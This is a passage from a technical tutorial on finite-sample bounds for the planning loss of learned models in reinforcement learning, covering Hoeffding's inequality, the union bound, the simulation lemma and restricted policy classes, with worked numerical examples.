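# Finite-sample bounds on the planning loss of learned models over a restricted policy class

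## Learned models, planning loss and policy classes

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent estimates from data how its environment responds to its actions, then plans using that estimate. The estimate always contains errors, and because planning searches for whatever scores best in the estimate, it favours behaviour that looks good only because of those errors. Finite-sample bounds on planning loss limit how much reward the agent loses by planning in the estimate and acting in the real environment, given the amount of data and the set of behaviours the planner can choose from. Most of these bounds combine a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples strays from its expected value, with the union bound, which extends that limit from one candidate to many. The resulting bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

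### Markov decision processes

The environment in these theorems is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

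In this example, a machine is either working or faulty. While it works, the operator can run it fast or slow. Running it fast earns 1 per step and leaves it working with probability 0.5. Running it slow earns 0.8 and leaves it working with probability 0.9. When the machine is faulty, the operator can attempt a repair, which earns 0 and succeeds with probability 0.5, or keep running it, which earns 0.1 and leaves it faulty. The discount factor is 0.9.

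A deterministic policy $\pi$ assigns one action to each state, so there are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies in general and four for the machine. This number grows fast. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) ran experiments on random problems with only ten states and two actions, which already allow 1,024 policies.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. It satisfies

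$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

For the machine this is a pair of linear equations per policy, and solving them gives these values:

| When working | When faulty | Value from working | Value from faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | repair | 6.875 | 5.625 |
| fast | repair | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| slow | limp on | 4.68 | 1 |
| fast | limp on | 2.64 | 1 |

Running slow and repairing is best from both states, so it is the optimal policy, $\pi^*$. Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*), so excluding policies that randomise does not lower the best achievable value when the model is exact.

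The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. If the operator runs the working machine fast for a single step and then returns to the optimal policy, the value is 6.625, which is 0.25 below the optimum. Running fast at every opportunity lowers the value to 5.5. The loss from a mistake can be small when it is made once but large when it is repeated, and much of the mathematics of planning loss concerns how these losses accumulate.

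How long mistakes accumulate depends on the discount. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, and the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is 10 here. With rewards between 0 and 1, every value therefore lies between 0 and 10. The horizon is only a rough measure of how many future steps matter, since about 35 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the first ten steps.

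### Learning a model and planning in it

Suppose the operator knows the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities. The natural estimate is a count. With $n$ observed next states for each state-action pair,

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{count}(s,a,s')}{n}.$$

The learned model, $\hat M$, is the MDP with these frequencies in place of the true probabilities. It is also the maximum-likelihood model, the one under which the observed data are most probable. At $n = 1$, every action in $\hat M$ leads with certainty to the single successor sampled for it. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, point out that even this model lets the agent evaluate any behaviour, though with large error. They too treat rewards as known, on the ground that estimating them would not change how the required number of samples grows.

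The source of the $n$ samples makes a large difference. The cleanest theorems assume a generative model, which is a simulator or something equivalent. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, defines it as access that lets the learner query any state-action pair at any time and receive a next state and a reward, with all queries independent. Querying each of the machine's four pairs ten times gives forty evenly spread samples. Logged data are a fixed record of past operation that the learner cannot add to. If the factory has always run its machine slow, the log has no samples of fast running, and the formula above divides zero by zero, so unseen pairs need a convention. Jiang and colleagues, who collected most of their experimental data as short trajectories under random actions, gave every unseen pair a uniform distribution over next states and a reward of 0.5. Logged samples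 can also be dependent, which calls for concentration inequalities made for dependent data. Samples here come from a generative model until the discussion turns to logged data.

The simplest way to plan with a learned model $\hat M$ is certainty-equivalence planning, which means computing a policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal in $\hat M$ and following it as if $\hat M$ were exact. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call this approach optimal or near optimal in a surprising number of settings.

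A planner using the learned model can choose the wrong policy. Suppose the operator draws ten samples per pair, and three of the four counts match the true probabilities exactly. The fourth count is for fast running, where the true chance of a fault is one half but only two of the ten draws end in a fault. In the learned model, running fast and repairing is then worth 7.53 from the working state, against 6.875 for running slow and repairing, so the planner chooses to run fast. The probability of two or fewer faults in ten such draws is 5.5 per cent.

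The planning loss measures what the error costs:

$$\max_{s}\left[ V_M^{\pi^*}(s) - V_M^{\hat\pi}(s) \right].$$

The subscript $M$ marks the true environment. Both policies count at their true values, and the learned model matters only through the policy it leads to. For the unlucky operator the loss is 6.875 − 5.5 = 1.375 from the working state and 1.125 from the faulty one, so the planning loss is 1.375. It differs from the size of the planner's illusion, which is 7.53 − 5.5, or about 2.03. A learned model can inflate every policy's value and do no harm, provided the best policy still comes out on top. (Jiang and colleagues allow the planner a smaller discount factor than the one that judges the result. For now the two are the same.)

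### Certifying a policy that the data chose

If the operator had chosen fast running and repair before collecting any data, the estimated value of that policy would have been about as likely to be too low as too high. A small bias would remain because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a policy's value depends on the transition probabilities through a matrix inverse. Certainty-equivalence planning, by contrast, selects partly on estimation error, because the policy with the highest value in the learned model tends to be one whose errors raised its estimate.

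In *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by asking every candidate for one trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident and be chosen.

Coin tosses show the size of the effect. If 1,000 fair coins are tossed 100 times each, the coin with the most heads will typically show about 66, even though it is as fair as the rest. The probability that a coin picked beforehand shows 66 or more heads is only about 0.0009, but among 1,000 coins a result like this is expected.

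Hoeffding's inequality gives the guarantee for a single coin. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent random variables with the same mean $\mu$, each lying between $a$ and $b$, and let $\bar X$ be their average. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\Pr\left(|\bar X - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the error width

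$$\varepsilon = (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For variables between 0 and 1, the proof applies Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable exceeds $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$) to $e^{\lambda \sum_i (X_i - \mu)}$, where $\lambda > 0$. The probability that the average exceeds $\mu$ by more than $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}$ times the mean of this exponential. The exponential is a product with one factor per variable, so independence makes its mean the product of the factors' means, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each of those by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The resulting bound, $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n\varepsilon}$, is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for downward deviations, which gives the factor of 2 in the two-sided bound. Without independence, the mean of the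 product need not equal the product of the means, and Seldin warns that the average of dependent variables may never approach the mean.

The bound depends on the variables only through the endpoints of their range, a point emphasized in the abstract of Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted in 1994). This makes the bound easy to apply when the agent knows little about its environment. According to Bentkus's *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (2004), the paper's inequalities were not improved until 1995.

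For one coin with 100 tosses and $\delta = 0.05$, the width is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/200}$, or about 0.136. For the winning coin, with its 66 heads, this gives an interval from about 0.52 to 0.80, which excludes the coin's true probability of heads. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a coin chosen before the tosses, because we chose this coin after seeing the results. Usually about six or seven of the 1,000 coins will fall outside their own 0.136 intervals, and choosing the coin with the most heads tends to select one of them.

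*Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) states the remedy in the language of classifiers: since the data choose the function, the bound has to hold for every function in the class. The union bound delivers this. For any events $E_1,\dots,E_N$,

$$\Pr(E_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } E_N) \le \Pr(E_1) + \dots + \Pr(E_N).$$

Let $E_i$ be the event that coin $i$ strays from its true probability by at least $\varepsilon$. If each $E_i$ has probability at most $\delta/N$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ none of them happens. So replace $\delta$ by $\delta/N$ in Hoeffding's width:

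$$\varepsilon = (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ the width is about 0.230 on each side of the estimate, so the winner's interval now runs from 0.43 to 0.89 and contains one half. When every coin's estimate is accurate at the same time, the chosen coin's estimate is accurate however it was chosen, even if it was chosen for having the most heads. This simultaneous guarantee is called uniform convergence. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives it for a finite class in the same two steps, using Hoeffding's inequality and then the union bound.

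The interval widens slowly with the number of candidates. At 100 tosses per coin, a thousand candidates widen it by a factor of 1.7, from 0.136 to 0.230, and a million widen it only to 0.296. With a thousand candidates, 288 tosses per coin would bring the width back to 0.136. The bound is also loose, since fair coins violate the 0.230 guarantee in about 0.2 per cent of repetitions, well under the permitted 5 per cent.

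The logarithm of the class size can still be large if the class is large enough. In Seldin's example, a learner tries to predict from student ID numbers whether each student's birthday falls on an even or an odd date. There are $2n$ students, the class contains all $2^{2n}$ ways of labelling them, and the data cover $n$ random draws. Some labelling fits the data perfectly, but its expected error is still at least one quarter, because at least half the students are missing from the data and their labels are guesses. The error width for this class is at least $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, about 0.83, however large $n$ is. The set of all deterministic policies raises a similar worry, since the logarithm of its size, $|S|\ln|A|$, grows in proportion to the number of states.

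### One dataset for every policy

Each of the 1,000 coins had its own tosses, 100,000 in all, but a single dataset can certify 1,000 policies. The method would be useless for planning if each policy needed a separate dataset. The policies can share data because the union bound holds for any events, even dependent ones. Overlap between the events only makes the probability that at least one occurs smaller than the sum of their probabilities.

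Suppose 1,000 people each write down a sequence of 100 calls, heads or tails, before a single fair coin is tossed 100 times. Each person's number of correct calls has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 fair tosses, so Hoeffding's inequality covers each person separately. The scores depend heavily on one another because they all come from the same tosses, but the width that covers everyone is still 0.230. The same 100 tosses can therefore be used to score everyone, whereas separate tosses for each person would require 100,000. The argument does require the tosses that make up each score to be independent.

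Policies are in the same position as these callers. All four policies share the machine's forty samples, and both policies that run fast use the same ten samples of fast running. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe an older planning method that also reuses samples, evaluating every policy in a class with one batch of randomly grown trees of possible futures.

The union bound is somewhat loose when policies are evaluated on the same data. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent hardly ever visits will have nearly the same error, yet the bound adds a separate failure probability for each. Seldin makes the general point that the richness of a class matters more than the number of its members, because similar candidates tend to do well by chance on the same data. Several later refinements of the basic bound use this fact.

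### Restriction loss and estimation error

The logarithm gives the planner a reason to consider fewer policies. Let $\Pi$ be the policy class, the set from which the planner chooses, and let $\pi_\Pi$ be the best policy in it. At any state $s$, with all values taken in the true environment,

$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) = \left[V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi_\Pi}(s)\right] + \left[V^{\pi_\Pi}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)\right].$$

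The first bracket is the restriction loss, the value given up because the class leaves out better policies. More data cannot reduce it. The second is the estimation error, which comes from choosing within the class on finite data and shrinks as samples accumulate. If each bracket is taken at its own worst state, the sum is an upper bound on the planning loss, since the two worst states may differ. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) uses an inequality of this form, with a shorter planning horizon as the restriction, and calls its two parts bias and variance. (A class may also lack a single policy that is best from every state. A theorem then has to name a starting state or a distribution over starting states.)

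Supervised learning has used this split for decades. Someone who picks a spam filter from a small set of rules can reliably identify the best one, but it may still be poor. A large set probably contains a better rule, but also many more bad ones that might fit the training messages by chance. Jiang and colleagues compare the samples behind $\hat M$ to the training set, the candidate policies to the candidate classifiers, and optimal planning in $\hat M$ to picking the classifier with the lowest training error. *What can I do here?* (2020) uses the same parallel for restrictions on actions, where allowing fewer actions makes the policy class smaller.

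Whether restricting the policy class helps depends on which policies are removed and how much data there is. Suppose the machine's operator has one sample per state-action pair. Half the time, the sampled repair fails, so the learned model predicts that repair never works and the planner keeps running the faulty machine, for a loss of 4.625 from the faulty state. A rule that every faulty machine must be repaired halves the class and prevents this mistake, with no restriction loss because the optimal policy already follows it. A rule that every working machine must be run fast also halves the class, but it has a loss of 1.375 even when the true model is known. With ten samples per pair, the planner will, for practical purposes, abandon repair only if all ten sampled repairs fail, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. The repair rule then provides almost no benefit, while the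 loss from the rule to run fast is still 1.375.

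## The basic bound for a finite policy class

Four short steps bound the estimation error. Suppose the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and draws $n$ independent next states for every state-action pair. Suppose also that it fixed the policy class $\Pi$ before seeing any of those samples. Let $\pi_\Pi$ be the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest true value from every state, and let $\hat\pi$ be the one with the highest value from every state in the learned model. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

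$$\max_s\left[V_M^{\pi_\Pi}(s)-V_M^{\hat\pi}(s)\right]\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A||\Pi|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, both policies exist, $\pi_\Pi$ is the optimal policy, and the left-hand side is the whole planning loss. If a class has no policy that is best from every state, the planner must instead maximise value from a start distribution, which changes the proof only slightly. The proof below follows Jiang and colleagues.

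### Step 1: from planning loss to value error

The two policies differ, and so do the two models, which makes a direct comparison awkward. Adding and subtracting each policy's value in the learned model separates the two differences. At any state (omitted to save space),

$$V_M^{\pi_\Pi}-V_M^{\hat\pi}=\left[V_M^{\pi_\Pi}-V_{\hat M}^{\pi_\Pi}\right]+\left[V_{\hat M}^{\pi_\Pi}-V_{\hat M}^{\hat\pi}\right]+\left[V_{\hat M}^{\hat\pi}-V_M^{\hat\pi}\right].$$

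The middle bracket is never positive, because the planner chose $\hat\pi$ for its value in $\hat M$. What remains is the amount by which the learned model undervalues the best policy, plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. Neither can exceed the largest value error in the class, so

$$V_M^{\pi_\Pi}-V_M^{\hat\pi}\le 2\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\max_s\left|V_M^\pi(s)-V_{\hat M}^\pi(s)\right|.$$

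The factor 2 comes from this. Only two policies appear in the three brackets, but $\hat\pi$ depends on the samples, as Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues note in their proof, so the bound has to hold for every policy in the class.

For the unlucky machine operator, who saw only two faults in ten fast runs, this step gives a loose bound. The learned model's value for slow running is correct, so the first bracket is zero. The middle bracket is 6.875 − 7.53, or about −0.66, and the last is 7.53 − 5.5, or about 2.03. The three add up to the true loss of 1.375. The step 1 bound is twice 2.03, about three times the true loss.

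### Step 2: the simulation lemma

A policy meets the learned model's transition errors again and again, and its value error combines all of them. The second step traces this back to an error in a single transition. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a policy $\pi$, define the one-step error

$$e_\pi(s,a)=\gamma\left|\sum_{s'}\left[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right]V_M^\pi(s')\right|.$$

This is the mistake a planner would make about action $a$ if it used the learned model for one transition and the policy's true values from then on. Now write the recursive equation for the value function (the Bellman equation) in both models, with $a=\pi(s)$, and subtract:

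$$V_{\hat M}^\pi(s)-V_M^\pi(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\left[\hat P-P\right]V_M^\pi(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P\left[V_{\hat M}^\pi(s')-V_M^\pi(s')\right].$$

Let $D$ be the policy's largest value error at any state, and $e$ its largest one-step error. The first sum is at most $e$ in size. The second is at most $\gamma D$, because it is a discounted average of errors that are themselves no larger than $D$. So $D\le e+\gamma D$, which rearranges to

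$$D\le\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact version of this result. The value error is the sum over states of the signed one-step error, weighted by the discounted number of visits the policy makes to each state in the learned model. For the unlucky operator, the one-step error of running fast is $0.9\times0.3\times(5.5-4.5)=0.27$, and the policy makes 7.53 discounted visits to the working state, so the value error is $0.27\times7.53=2.03$. The inequality replaces 7.53 with the largest possible discounted number of visits, 10, and gives 2.7.

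No factor smaller than $1/(1-\gamma)$ would work for every environment. A variant of an example from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, shows this. A device earns 1 per step but has a 10 per cent chance at each step of failing permanently and earning nothing afterwards. Its true value at discount 0.9 is 5.26. With ten samples, there is a 35 per cent chance that no failure appears in the data, and the learned model then values the device at 10. The one-step error is 0.474 and the value error is 4.74, which is larger by a factor of exactly ten, or $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the device never fails in the learned model and the same error recurs at every step.

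The name "simulation lemma" comes from Kearns and Singh, who proved a result of this kind in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They wanted an exploring agent to recognise when it had visited a state often enough to trust its model there. If every transition probability in the model is accurate to within a small tolerance, their lemma guarantees that the model's value for every policy from every state is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. In their analysis, the number of visits needed per state grows with the fourth power of both the number of states and $1/\varepsilon$. According to Kearns, Mansour and Ng's *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* (2002), Kearns and Singh had been the first to combine Bellman-equation calculations with uniform convergence, in 1999.

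Modern statements usually measure the model error by the total absolute error in the next-state probabilities, $\varepsilon_P=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}|\hat P-P|$, together with the largest reward error, $\varepsilon_R$. In the form used by *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), the value error of any policy is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

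*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the coefficient on the transition error is quadratic in the effective horizon, and that reward error is much less serious. At discount 0.99 with $R_{\max}=1$, an error of 0.01 in the rewards adds at most 1 to the value error, while a total error of 0.01 in the transitions can add as much as 49.5. This is another reason to treat the rewards as known.

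For long horizons this version can be very loose. As Lobel and Parr explain, its proof allows more probability to go astray at every step, even after all of it already has. At discount 0.99 with $\varepsilon_P=0.1$ and exact rewards, the formula gives 495, although no value exceeds 100. Their replacement, which for rewards between 0 and 1 is exact in the worst case, is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P/2)},$$

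and gives about 83. For small errors the two formulas nearly agree. The one-step error in the present proof can be sharper than the total error, because it weights each misplaced bit of probability by how much the policy's value changes. For the failing device it gives exactly 4.74, whereas the formula with $\varepsilon_P$ gives 9.

### Step 3: Hoeffding's inequality for one state, action and policy

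Fix a state $s$, an action $a$ and a policy $\pi$, and let $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ be the sampled next states for that pair. Each sample gives a number

$$X_i=R(s,a)+\gamma V_M^\pi(s'_i).$$

These numbers are independent, they lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and their mean is $Q_M^\pi(s,a)$. The distance between their average and that mean is exactly the one-step error. By Hoeffding's inequality, then, with probability at least $1-\delta'$,

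$$e_\pi(s,a)\le\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2n}}.$$

The planner can't calculate the $X_i$ because it does not know the true value function $V_M^\pi$, but the proof doesn't need it to. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the function be fixed and its range known, and $V_M^\pi$ is fixed because it depends on the environment and the policy, not on the samples.

The argument would fail with the learned value function $V_{\hat M}^\pi$ in place of the true one. Whenever the policy can return to $s$ and take $a$ again, the samples from that pair help to determine $V_{\hat M}^\pi$. Each $X_i$ would then depend on a function computed from the same samples, so the $X_i$ would no longer be independent, and their average could be biased. This is why step 2 splits the value error as it does. An equally correct split has the learned values in the one-step error and the true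 transition probabilities in the remaining sum. Zhang (2025), in *Generative Models*, states both forms for problems with a fixed number of steps. His coarse analysis uses the form with learned values, so it must control the error in the entire next-state distribution, and the resulting bound has a factor of $|S|$ outside the square root.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the value function to be independent of the samples it is applied to, and using the true value function is one way to ensure this. Jamieson's *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives another for problems with a fixed number of steps and separate samples for each step. The estimated value of the remaining steps then depends only on samples from those later steps. Conditional on those samples, the estimate is fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the samples from the current step. In a discounted problem, the same samples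 are used for every step, so this argument does not apply.

The theorem's range is cautious for the machine example. Under the policy that runs fast and repairs, a fast run yields $X_i=5.95$ if the machine keeps working and 5.05 if it breaks. These values differ by only 0.9, so someone who knew the true values could use a width of 0.39 at ten samples and $\delta'=0.05$. The theorem covers any environment with rewards between 0 and 1, so it uses the full range of 10, which gives a width of 4.3, compared with an actual one-step error of 0.27.

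### Step 4: the union bound over all triples

There are $|S||A||\Pi|$ combinations of state, action and policy. If we allow each a failure probability of $\delta'=\delta/(|S||A||\Pi|)$, then by the union bound all the one-step errors are small simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. Multiplying the one-step bound by $1/(1-\gamma)$ from step 2 and by 2 from step 1 completes the proof.

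| Factor in the bound | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $2$ in front | Step 1: value errors of two policies, the best and the chosen one |
| $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Step 2: one-step errors accumulate over the effective horizon |
| $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ | Step 3: the range of the values that the samples average |
| $1/\sqrt{2n}$, and the 2 inside the logarithm | Step 3: Hoeffding's inequality in its two-sided form |
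| $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert\lvert\Pi\rvert$ inside the logarithm | Step 4: the number of events in the union bound |

The effective horizon is therefore squared because one factor comes from how large values can be and the other from errors repeating. The number of policies enters only in step 4, which is why the bound contains only its logarithm.

### Ten states and two actions

Suppose a problem has ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards up to 1. The planner draws 10,000 samples per state-action pair and accepts a failure probability of 0.05. The factor in front of the square root is 200. If the class contains all 1,024 deterministic policies, the logarithm is $\ln(819{,}200)\approx13.6$, and the bound is about 5.2. No policy can be worth more than 10, so even with 200,000 samples in total, the bound rules out only losses above about half the maximum.

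If the class contains a single policy, the bound is still 3.7, even though the true estimation error is zero because the planner has no other policy to choose. The 3.7 is twice the possible error in that policy's estimated value. Such an error may well exist, but it does not change what the agent does. The proof controls the accuracy of every estimate, although the choice depends only on their ranking.

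The bound is also loose for classes with more than one policy. For the machine, with its two states and four policies, the same settings give a bound of 3.6. A planner with otherwise accurate estimates would prefer fast running only if the machine survived more than 72 per cent of its observed fast runs, but the true survival rate is 50 per cent. With 10,000 runs, that difference is 44 standard deviations, so the loss is effectively zero. The machine's best policy is clearly better than the others, and the bound does not take such gaps into account.

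We can tighten the bound slightly by keeping the one-step error's factor of $\gamma$, which the final bound drops, and by removing $|A|$ from the logarithm, since the proof above needs only the action that each policy takes. (Jiang and colleagues include $|A|$ because they bound Q-functions.) Together these changes reduce the bound from 5.2 to 4.6.

The bound is more informative about the price of extra policies. The table keeps everything else in the ten-state example fixed:

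| Policies in the class | Bound at $n=10{,}000$ | Samples per pair for a bound of 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 4,900 |
| 1,024 | 5.2 | 10,000 |
| 2,048 | 5.3 | 10,500 |
| 1,048,576 | 6.4 | 15,100 |

Doubling the class adds $\ln 2$ to the logarithm and requires about 5 per cent more samples. Squaring its size, from about a thousand policies to about a million, requires 51 per cent more. However large the class, squaring its size never more than doubles the samples required, because it doubles only one part of the logarithm. A class of more than 1,024 policies must include some that randomise between actions, and the proof covers these too because their one-step errors are averages over actions.

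With two actions, going from ten states to twenty squares the number of deterministic policies. The requirement then rises to 15,600 samples per state-action pair, and the number of pairs doubles, so the total rises from 200,000 samples to about 624,000.

Solving the bound for $n$ shows what accuracy costs. To guarantee an estimation error of at most $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have

$$n\ge\frac{2R_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

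With all 1,024 policies, a loss bound of 1 requires about 272,000 samples per pair. With fewer than about 2,700, the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss of 10 and so guarantees nothing. The required sample size grows much faster with the horizon than with the number of policies. Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000 for the same $\varepsilon$, or by 100 if $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the maximum value.

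Part of this dependence on the horizon is an artefact of the proof, because steps 2 and 3 assume worst cases that can't both happen. The worst case for Hoeffding's inequality, in step 3, is that half the next states are worth 10 and half are worth nothing. But a state worth 10 must earn the full reward forever, which leaves no uncertainty after it, so the error can't repeat at every step as step 2 assumes.

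Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues remove some of the excess while still taking a union bound over all policies. In a problem with $H$ steps and separate samples for each step, they pick one sample for each combination of state, action and step. These samples define a deterministic environment, which they call a world, and a policy's value in that world is an unbiased estimate of its true value. They prove that the policy's value in the learned model equals the average of its values over all possible worlds. These values are not independent, because worlds can share samples, but the average can be regrouped into batches of $n$ worlds that share no samples. A lesser-known inequality from Hoeffding's 1963 paper covers averages of this kind. It applies directly to whole returns, so the proof skips step 2 and the bound has no factor for accumulated errors.

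For discounted problems, they adapt the argument by cutting off the distant future and bounding the bias from worlds that use the same sample twice. The number of samples per pair then grows, up to logarithms and for very small $\delta$, with the third power of the effective horizon instead of the fourth. Their constants are larger, however, so their theorem requires fewer samples only at much longer horizons. In the ten-state example, it requires about 2.1 million samples per pair for a loss of at most 1, roughly eight times the figure from the four-step proof.

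### Fixing the class before seeing the data

In step 4, $|\Pi|$ must count every policy the data could have led the planner to choose. Counting only the policies that look interesting after seeing the data can make the bound false, as the following example shows.

From a start state, every action leads to one of 1,000 rooms, all equally likely. In each room, one action earns 1 per step forever and the other earns nothing forever. The planner draws 100 samples from the start state. One policy takes the earning action in the sampled rooms and the worthless action in all the others. In the learned model, the other rooms have probability zero, so this policy is worth 9 from the start state, the highest value possible. Its true value is at most 0.9, because the sample contains at most 100 of the 1,000 rooms.

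If the class were defined after seeing the samples to contain only this policy, the calculated error width at the start state would be 1.2 for $\delta=0.05$, but the actual error is at least 8.1. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply because which rooms had a high value depended on the samples. A class fixed in advance would have needed a matching policy for every set of rooms that the sample might have hit. If it contains all $2^{1000}$ ways of assigning actions to rooms, the width is 16.8, which is larger than any value in the problem, so the bound holds but is uninformative.

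The class can still depend on anything known before sampling. For example, Jiang and colleagues use the class of all policies that are optimal under some transition function, given the known rewards and the planning discount. This class includes both the optimal policy and the planner's choice whatever the samples are, and its size varies with the planning discount.

A planner can use data to shorten its list of policies by splitting the samples, using one half to select a shortlist and the other half to choose from it. Because the shortlist does not depend on the second half, the theorem applies with the smaller class and the smaller $n$. In the ten-state example, splitting worsens the bound from 5.2 for all 1,024 policies with the full data to 6.0 for ten shortlisted policies with 5,000 fresh samples per pair. The bound of 6.0 also covers only the loss relative to the best policy on the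 shortlist, which may have left out a better one.

Zhang also notes that Hoeffding's inequality still holds for a random number of samples $n$ if $n$ does not depend on the sampled outcomes. A planner that keeps sampling until its preferred policy looks good enough violates this condition. The remedy is a further union bound over all the sample sizes at which it might have stopped. If it could have stopped at any size up to 10,000, this adds $\ln(10{,}000)\approx9.2$ to the logarithm and raises the bound at 10,000 samples from 5.2 to 6.8.

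### Classes with no policy that is best everywhere

Suppose a robot starts in one of two corridors and stays there. In the first, going left earns 1 per step and going right earns nothing. In the second, the rewards are reversed. If the class contains only "always left" and "always right", each policy has value 10 from one corridor and 0 from the other. Which policy is better depends on how likely the robot is to start in each corridor.

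Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over starting states, and let $J_M(\pi)=\sum_s\mu(s)V_M^\pi(s)$ be the policy's average value under it. The planner chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ in $\Pi$ with the highest $J_{\hat M}$, and $\pi_\Pi$ now denotes the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest $J_M$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_M(\pi^*)-J_M(\hat\pi)\le\left[J_M(\pi^*)-J_M(\pi_\Pi)\right]+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A||\Pi|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

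The bracketed term is the restriction loss. If the robot starts in the first corridor 70 per cent of the time, "always left" is worth 7 on average and the best unrestricted policy is worth 10, so the restriction loss is 3.

The proof is nearly the same. Step 1 uses $J$ in place of the value at a single state, and its middle bracket is still never positive because $\hat\pi$ maximises $J_{\hat M}$ over the class. The error in $J$ is an average of the errors at the individual states, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Steps 2 to 4 then apply unchanged. *What can I do here?* uses the same steps for a class defined by restricted actions, with an extra term for the gap between the actions' intended and true outcomes.

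This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because it holds only on average over the starting states, so the policy can be poor from a state that is unlikely under $\mu$. A related problem arises in the example with 1,000 rooms. A planner that maximises value from every state in the learned model takes the earning action in every room. For a planner that maximises value only from the start state, that policy ties with the one that fails in at least 900 rooms.

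Planning can also be harder over a restricted class. Dynamic programming finds the best of all deterministic policies by choosing the best action at each state separately, but in an arbitrary class the choice at one state may limit the choices at others. The direct alternative is to evaluate every policy in $\hat M$ by solving a system of $|S|$ linear equations for each, which is feasible for a thousand policies but not for $2^{1000}$. If the planner returns a policy whose value in $\hat M$ is within $\eta$ of the best in the class, the middle bracket in step 1 is at most $\eta$, and the bound grows by $\eta$.

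We can use the theorem with the restriction loss included to compare a small class with a large one. In the ten-state example, reducing the class from 1,024 policies to 32 lowers the estimation term from 5.2 to 4.5, so the smaller class has the better guarantee only if its restriction loss is below about 0.7. That threshold drops to about 0.23 with 100,000 samples per pair and 0.07 with a million. These thresholds come from comparing two loose upper bounds, so the class with the better guarantee may have the larger true loss.

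## Planning with a shorter horizon

In the basic bound, the required number of samples grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon. The problem fixes the discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ used to evaluate the policy, but a planner can compute the policy with a smaller planning discount $\gamma$. People have long done this to save computation. Jiang and colleagues argue that it can also give a better policy when the model is learned from limited data, because a smaller planning discount makes the policy class smaller.

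### The policies a planning discount allows

For a known reward function $R$, their class is

$$\Pi_{R,\gamma}=\{\pi:\ \pi\text{ is optimal in }(S,A,P',R,\gamma)\text{ for some transition function }P'\}.$$

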